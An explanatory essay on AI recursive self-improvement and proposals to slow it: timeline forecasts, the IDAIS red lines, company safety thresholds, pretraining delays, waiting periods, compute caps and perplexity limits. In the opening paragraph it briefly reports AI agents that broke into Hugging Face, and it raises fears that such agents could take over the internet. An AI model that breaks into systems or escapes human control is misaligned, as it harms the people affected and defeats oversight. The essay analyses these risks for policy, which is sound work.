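In June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Jack Clark thought some models could be capable of fully automated recursive self-improvement within two years. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worried that more capable agents that behaved as badly as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop.

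Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slower takeoff, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is one of the shortest timelines, but it needn't contradict his older view, because a takeoff that is slow by his definition can still leave little time to react. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030.

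Mowshowitz links many of these changes of mind to METR's report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though the speed-up might not continue.

In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), two academics disagree about the same developments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that for years people have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Efforts to get models to train and improve new ones have brought minor gains, he says, but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps, and he calls full automation probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

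Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because people are slow to adopt even very capable technology. Favaro and Clark accept that progress could stall if the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more compute and data. Further progress might then need a new idea as important as the transformer. They think a stall is unlikely because nothing they can measure has started to level off.

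Part of the dispute is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In the broad sense, it has already begun, so "longer-term" is the wrong label. The evidence doesn't rule out full automation being a year away or decades away, so a government that plans as if it were decades away is making a strong assumption.

### From "strict controls" to red lines

Principle 22 required strict controls on self-improving systems but did not specify which controls. In March 2024, 24 experts agreed on a more precise requirement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. AI Safety in China lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, among the signatories.

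IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as improvement. Because the statement requires assistance as well as approval, the red line covers full automation but not acceleration. An AI system that built its successor alone would cross the line even if a manager had approved the work. A laboratory whose engineers directed coding assistants would stay within it, even if progress became ten times faster. The red line also depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers intended, so it covers self-improving systems that Principle 22 leaves out because they were not "designed" to improve themselves.

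The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to demonstrate that their systems wouldn't cross the line. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. These proposals aren't binding. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers must demonstrate to the authorities in their own country that their systems won't cross the line.

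AI companies have set thresholds of their own, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions had two levels each:

| Company | What triggers the rule | What must then happen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tighter security |
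| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, first level | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Tighter security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Anthropic, second level | The model dramatically speeds up AI progress | Still tighter security |
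| Google DeepMind, first level | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security and a safety review before wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind, second level | The model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Still tighter security and a safety review |

In every case the company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that outside groups tested the biological and cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, but none tested self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need.

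OpenAI's second test for the Critical level would also take effect late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before the company had to stop.

The thresholds are changing too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By 2026 Anthropic was using the warning sign mentioned earlier, a doubling in the pace of progress.

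The law is less specific than the companies are. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing severe risks. But developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and the European Commission's AI Office can then examine those limits. California's act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, but it sets no threshold for self-improvement.

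### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The ban would apply to superintelligence, a possible result of self-improvement, but the statement does not specify how much AI research a company may automate before reaching that point.

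In June 2026 Favaro and Clark asked for less, wanting the world only to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They would also have to check on one another, which would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause immediately on its own, but the main effect would be that another company took the lead.

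An open letter then called for government help to build the missing tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request for an international effort that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Chan and colleagues had similar aims in their September white paper. Olson reports that they asked for more government insight into how far companies have automated AI research, mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for tests of powerful systems, and ways to pause certain work.

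Two weeks earlier, Amodei had proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down two days before. Such agreement does little to constrain a company until someone sets a limit.

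On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

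As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require a similar wait. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect of each measure. Most of the figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that each company use no more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, and that auditors check how companies use their compute.

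| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
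| 15% cap on research compute | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The first figure is so small because delaying training doesn't stop research. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

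Waiting before using a new model also delays research by less than the length of the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work researchers do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days (14/1.2) with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back only 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait sets them back seven days.

A fixed wait slows progress more as each model contributes more to building the next. It also sets a minimum generation time, because no model can help build its successor until the wait is over. Ord's proof shows that capability then can't become infinite at a finite date. But speed still grew 16-fold a year in the earlier example with a three-month minimum, which is about as long as Amodei's 90 days. And if the rule applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might avoid it by making a series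 of small improvements.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. In September, Amodei hoped pacing would provide an extra year or two, which is much longer than either delay.

All these estimates come from one group or its model, and its members want a much longer pause. The timeline in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has also been somewhat too fast. The exact number of days therefore deserves little trust, but the reason a six-week training delay achieves so little doesn't depend on the model.

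Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic could lose a large part of its lead while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system barely changes. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the time refining those models anyway. Evaluators inside the company could find out whether that's true, but outsiders can't.

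In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when he should stop the car.

California may turn two of these ideas into law. On 8 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Its triggers are much easier to check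 than "a superhuman research agent", because an auditor can find them in accounts and computer logs.

### The case against restriction

Delaying AI development could also harm patients. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a two-year halt could mean that millions of people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured. But new treatments also depend on more than AI research. Favaro and Clark point out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

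Some restrictions would also leave more computing power for serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A hospital could then use existing models more, though it would wait longer for better ones.

Rivals who keep going are a bigger problem. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk in particular would never agree to one. Three months later, Musk's company was among those that endorsed pacing, but it has not yet shown that it will accept a limit.

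China is harder to include. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because, he says, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a longer halt could give away the lead. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead, so the United States should pause now and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take.

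Suspicion makes a deal less likely. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, stresses that Anthropic had filed to sell shares days before its June essay. It also describes the essay as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause, whereas Favaro and Clark had asked for the option to do so. However, Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

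The third difficulty is telling self-improvement apart from ordinary engineering. Lifland quotes Amodei's description of a spectrum, from models that make the arithmetic on chips more efficient to models that build their successors without humans understanding how. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in the software that assigns jobs to a company's computers, and the fix makes every later experiment run a little faster. If the 14-day rule covers this fix, it covers much of the company's engineering, but if it doesn't, many small fixes could add up to the acceleration the rule is meant to prevent.

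One alternative is to measure the model instead of classifying the work. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Companies would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity for a time.

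Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, like the idea but prefer other measures. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

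Luuk would rather restrict what AI systems may do and know than how intelligent they are. A developer could require human authorisation for important actions, limit the damage any one system can do, and keep dangerous knowledge secret. This avoids having to define self-improvement, and it also protects people from existing systems. But Luuk recommends keeping "physics in the loop" because purely digital work has few natural delays, and most AI research is digital.

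### Reasons to act or relax

Supporters of restriction have named different conditions for lifting it. Pachocki's limits would last until developers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, which companies would have to define. Lifland wants high confidence that people know how to build dangerous systems safely. Amodei instead emphasizes a condition for stopping. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders would struggle to tell when a company, especially one with shareholders, had reached that belief.

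Sceptics have been less explicit, but their arguments suggest tests. Thickstun's doubts rest on the lack of creative leaps, so an AI system that independently found an improvement as important as the transformer would be strong evidence against them. Falling returns from compute and research across many kinds of work would be evidence against predictions of an explosion. Favaro and Clark say that, of the futures they consider, a stall would give governments the most time to prepare.

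The pace of AI progress bears most directly on both sides' expectations, but measuring it takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If progress were ten times faster than normal, more than two years of ordinary progress would happen during an assessment of that length, so any threshold based on the pace of progress would have to be set well below the pace people fear.
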